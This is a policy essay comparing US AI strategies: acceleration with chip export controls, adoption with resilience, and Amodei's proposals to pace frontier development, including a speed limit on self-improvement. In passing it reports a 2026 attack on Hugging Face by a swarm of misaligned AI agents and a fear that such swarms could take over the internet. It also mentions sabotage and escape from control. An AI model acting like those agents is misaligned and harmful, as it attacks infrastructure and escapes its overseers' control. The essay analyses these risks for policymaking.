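A government has to choose its AI policy before it knows whether superintelligence will soon give one country dominance or whether AI will change economies gradually. Officials who pick a policy to suit the future they expect also need to know what damage it would do if they were wrong. The three main programmes are accelerating frontier AI while denying rivals the means to catch up, promoting adoption while preparing society for harm, and pacing AI development.

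### Accelerate and deny

At home, this programme speeds up permits for data centres and power stations and places few rules on developers. Abroad, it restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, limits Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and tries to stop theft and distillation of American models. Governments of both parties have adopted parts of it. Transformer cites a January 2025 Axios report that President Biden's senior officials brought every background conversation back to China. In May 2026 the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) urged the government to carry out the AI Action Plan quickly so that America would win "the defining competition of the 21st century". It also called the race a marathon, not a sprint, so Ding's metaphor is compatible with the programme he opposes.

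The programme has no obvious stopping point, because a government can't tell when to stop paying for a larger lead unless it knows how large a lead is enough. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and wants democracies to be strong enough to deter aggression. But he asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a small advantage in models should matter more than factories, energy, engineers and allies.

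China's fairly calm response to American talk of an AI race is weak evidence of how it would respond to an open American bid for dominance. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that for most of the time Americans have talked about a race, it was unclear whether they meant world domination or ordinary economic competition. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of racing, that America loses nothing by racing because China would race anyway.

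### Promote adoption and prepare for harm

In the strategy that RAND published in September 2025, Ding proposes that the United States train for an "AI diffusion marathon". Most of the paper is about how to carry out a national plan for adopting AI. One of his earlier articles suggests which measures he favours. Knowt's study notes on it, *The Innovation Fallacy*, list more support for community colleges, centres where manufacturers can test new technology, and field services that help smaller firms install it. The notes also give his reason for not relying on export controls, which is that no country has managed to monopolise a fundamental innovation.

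Timing is central to Ding's case. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he describes a team of three software engineers who, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up poor work by AI. Their main job had to change from writing software to designing the conditions in which AI agents worked and monitoring the results. He expects such changes to take far longer in an economy or an army. If AI begins to affect national power in ten years or more, rather than in 2026 or 2028, he thinks the balance between policies shifts. A two-year college course that starts in 2027 is almost useless in a contest that ends in 2029, but if the contest ends in 2037, its graduates could work for eight years before then.

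Adoption doesn't follow automatically from invention. CSIS's *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* gives the example of early cars. French and German engineers led at first, but their cars were too expensive for most people and had few good roads to run on. The United States overtook them with the moving assembly line, higher wages and road building. SeedAI's *AI Ready America Workshop Report*, which draws on a meeting of about 100 experts, says America already has many of the institutions that could spread AI, including libraries, community colleges, small business centres and the extension service that has long advised farmers. These institutions lack staff, training and steady funding, so a government could begin by paying for them properly.

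In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor add that regulation can speed up adoption. They say that a 2000 American law making electronic signatures valid helped online commerce, and that clear rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. They warn against rules that treat a whole field as high-risk. Such a rule for insurance might impose the same duties on software that reads scanned forms as on software that denies claims. They also warn governments against adopting AI too hastily, as when New York City released a chatbot without adequate testing and it told businesses to break the law.

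The other half of their programme is resilience, the capacity of institutions and infrastructure to withstand and recover from AI-related harm, whatever its source. Developers often can't discover a model's risks before people use it, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare to limit the damage. They sort the measures into four groups. The first protects democratic foundations such as the free press and fair labour markets. The second builds expertise through research on risk, technical staff in government and transparency rules for developers. The third provides specific defences, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They call these three groups "no regret" policies. The fourth, which includes open models and competition among regulators, helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

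"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. It argues that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that falling costs will make the limits harder to enforce. If everyone depended on a few approved models, one flaw would expose all their users at once, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the near-universal use of Microsoft Windows. A country that had relied on keeping models secret would also have little protection once somebody leaked one.

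Events in 2026 count against one part of this advice. Narayanan and Kapoor want control over AI to be held at the lowest possible level, by users and the organisations that deploy it more than by the developer. Hugging Face could have had better defences in July, but OpenAI's agents had no users yet, so only OpenAI could have contained them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. This is hard to turn into an objection to any particular policy. There is a more practical objection to their advice on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote these models cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, but a government can't recall a model that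 thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Adoption as another race

Ding's marathon is still a contest with China, and in a newspaper interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he argues that it will decide the two countries' technological rivalry. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races, including one to bring AI into the economy and another to bring it into national security organisations. Such accounts still describe a rivalry and change only what is measured. A government that wants the higher adoption rate can still treat a rival's progress as its own loss, and may be tempted to count AI tools without checking whether they work.

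*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) proposes a better measure, the net benefits a country accumulates from AI after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Careless adoption would then lower a country's score. Jackson presents resilience as a competitive advantage, an argument that could persuade officials who care more about beating China than about safety.

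Stack export has a different aim, which is to make other countries depend on American technology. Papers by two student fellows at Georgetown University show how easily people confuse this aim with adoption at home. Masoud (2026), in *Diffuse and Democratize*, wants the United States to compete over what the world will "use, trust, and depend on", whereas Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, wants American consumers to benefit. A contract with a foreign ministry does not help a clinic in Ohio adopt AI. Stack export could also obstruct pacing, because an agreement would have to cover each additional country that buys large numbers of advanced chips.

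### Slow the frontier

The best-known supporters of pacing work for the companies it would slow down. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They warned that companies may be close to automating this research and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter.

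Some signatories had doubts, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. His reasoning holds in either future, because a government that prepares to slow AI development and never has to do it loses only what it spent on preparing.

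Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for a slower pace now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to reveal much about these dangers, but that with today's models an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

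His plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, which would require the US government to exempt them from antitrust law. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders monitor the company but doesn't slow its development.

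Anthropic has since slowed down slightly on its own. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also trying out a rule that when a new model advances the frontier, it can't help improve the next generation until 14 days after its own training ends. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause but asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and rules that pace the frontier as a whole.

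The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to advance the next one. The faster AI improves itself, the more the wait would slow it. If automated researchers could produce a new generation every 30 days, a 75-day wait would make the cycle 105 days, or 3.5 times as long. If a generation took a year, the same wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about a fifth, and probably by less, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime. The rule would therefore delay progress only slightly if change were gradual.

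The rest of the proposal is harder to judge. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would let regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't specify the thresholds. The rule could block almost every model or none, depending on where the agency set them.

Critics also disagree about who should have this power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting companies police themselves, especially one that is winning and preparing to go public. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this objection by giving the power to an agency. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, considers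 the regulator the plan's weak point and expects the leading companies to write the rules and keep others out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which would protect most start-ups, but not one that tries to reach the frontier.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants stronger measures, doubts that audits will have consequences. He also thinks the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, evaluators may be unable to confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace, and the later steps of Amodei's plan depend on that confirmation.

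### Can a leader slow down and stay ahead?

Amodei accepts much of the case for racing. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he supports chip controls, better protection against model theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also admits that a company that stays ahead speeds up the whole field. A country can want a lead and still give up part of it for safety, but the size of the lead limits how much it can give up.

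Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei saying that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He hopes to gain a year or two. If the United States alone slowed down by a year, it would lose all of a 12-month lead, or fall behind if the lead were 6 months. Even a six-week delay by every American laboratory would use up 12 to 23 per cent of the lead. Anthropic's delay uses up less because its American rivals keep going, but for the same reason it gives the world little extra time.

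The United States could accept a longer delay if its lead grew or if China slowed down too. Amodei wants both, but his main way to increase the lead is chip controls, which give China a reason to distrust the offer of a joint slowdown. After his September essay, the state newspaper Global Times accused him of trying to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei compares his speed limit to the missile treaties of the 1970s. But the United States signed the first of those treaties after it had stopped seeking superiority, and Amodei still wants America to lead.

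### When a programme meets the wrong world

Each programme has characteristic ways of failing, even in the world it was designed for.

| Programme | If a decisive endpoint is near | If change is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate and deny | Rivals race harder or attack, or developers lose control of what they build | Money goes to the frontier while firms adopt AI slowly, weak rules leave ordinary harms unchecked, and China builds its own chips |
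| Promote adoption and resilience | A rival gets there first, open models spread dangerous abilities, and institutions have no time to adapt | Agencies buy tools that don't work, and training reaches the firms that need it least |
| Pace the frontier | A rival outside the agreement overtakes, or companies waste the time they gain | Patients and firms wait longer for useful models, and rules protect the largest companies from competition |

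The table simplifies by assuming only two worlds. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article reposted by Kritik Bakis, argues that American strategy should also depend on how hard it is for others to catch up and whether China is racing. Denying chips to China, for instance, achieves more when followers can't easily copy the leader. Still, the choice between the first two programmes depends mainly on how likely the decisive world is and how dangerous racing would be in it.

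### How likely must a decisive endpoint be?

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the choice. Suppose accelerating does no harm in the decisive world but 20 units of harm in the gradual world, because the government wastes money and neglects adoption. Promoting adoption alone does no harm in the gradual world but 100 units in the decisive world, because a rival gains dominance. If p is the probability of the decisive world, the expected harm is 20(1 − p) from accelerating and 100p from promoting adoption alone. The two are equal when p is 1 in 6, so the government should accelerate if it thinks the decisive world is more likely than that.

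This assumes that racing is safe in the decisive world, where AI is most powerful. Suppose instead that racing makes war or loss of control more likely there, with an expected harm of 60. The expected harm from accelerating is then 60p + 20(1 − p), and the threshold for accelerating rises to 1 in 3. If the harm from racing were 100 or more, accelerating would never be the better choice, however close the endpoint was. Two officials who both put the chance of the decisive world at 25 per cent could therefore disagree about whether to accelerate simply because only one of them thinks racing is dangerous.

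The government could also promote adoption and add basic precautions, such as securing models, testing them and reporting incidents. Suppose this policy leads to a loss of 5 in the gradual world and reduces the loss in the decisive world from 100 to 70.

| Choice | Cost in the decisive world | Cost in the gradual world | Expected cost if p is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, if racing is safe | 0 | 20 | 15 |
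| Accelerate, if racing is dangerous | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Adoption alone | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Adoption with precautions | 70 | 5 | 21 |

Adoption with precautions is the best of these choices when p is between 14 and 60 per cent if racing is dangerous, but that range narrows to between 14 and 18 per cent if racing is safe. A government could add the same precautions to acceleration, which would make racing less dangerous.

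Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation because nobody can estimate p properly. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. This is a good reason not to choose a policy by a threshold alone. But a government that refuses to estimate p still has to choose, and its choice implies some view of the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor think it should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if its main assumptions are wrong.

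### Measures that make sense in both worlds

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six model strategies and ends with "no-regret steps" that could come first in any of them. The arguments above support five measures, though not equally in both worlds.

| Measure | Value if a decisive endpoint is near | Value if change is gradual |
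|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Stops a rival from stealing an automated researcher | Keeps criminals from running stolen models without safeguards |
| Incident reporting | Warns governments that developers are losing control | Shows regulators which products cause harm |
| Independent testing | Reveals dangerous abilities before a model helps build the next | Tells hospitals and other buyers whether a tool works |
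| Cyber defence | Makes sabotage and escape harder | Protects hospitals and power grids from ordinary criminals |
| Workforce skills | Little, because training takes years | Removes one of the main obstacles to adoption |

How these policies are written matters as much as which ones are chosen. A rule that required companies to report incidents only after releasing a product would have missed the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei wants companies to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, which would cover tests before release. Securing models also takes a lot of work. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

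Some strong opponents in this debate agree on many of these policies. In late 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote "AI 2027", a scenario about a US-China race to AGI. They agreed that transparency, audits and incident reporting are worthwhile, and that governments need the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that adoption across the economy is generally good, that nobody should hand critical systems over to today's AI, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagreed about how soon AI would become far more capable than people. Their agreement shows that a government doesn't have to settle that question before it adopts these measures, though it doesn't show that the measures would be enough if Kokotajlo is right.

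### Measures that depend on the framing

Other policies are sound only if the framing behind them is right. Promoting open models makes sense if change is gradual, because it gives defenders, researchers and small firms access to good AI, but it would be reckless if the next model could help a rival build a superintelligence. Licences that allow only a few companies to build frontier AI might help governments watch a superintelligence project, but if change is gradual they would mostly protect those companies from competition. Selling advanced chips to China is also much easier to defend if no decisive endpoint is near.

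When officials have to choose such a policy without knowing which framing is right, they should consider how easily they could reverse it. Washington can lift a ban on chip sales within weeks, but it can't get back chips that Chinese companies have already installed. Published model weights can't be recalled either, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed for another year can still publish it later. This favours restriction at first, but restrictions can have lasting effects too. If China responds to a ban by building a competitive chip industry, lifting the ban won't bring back the customers American chipmakers lost.
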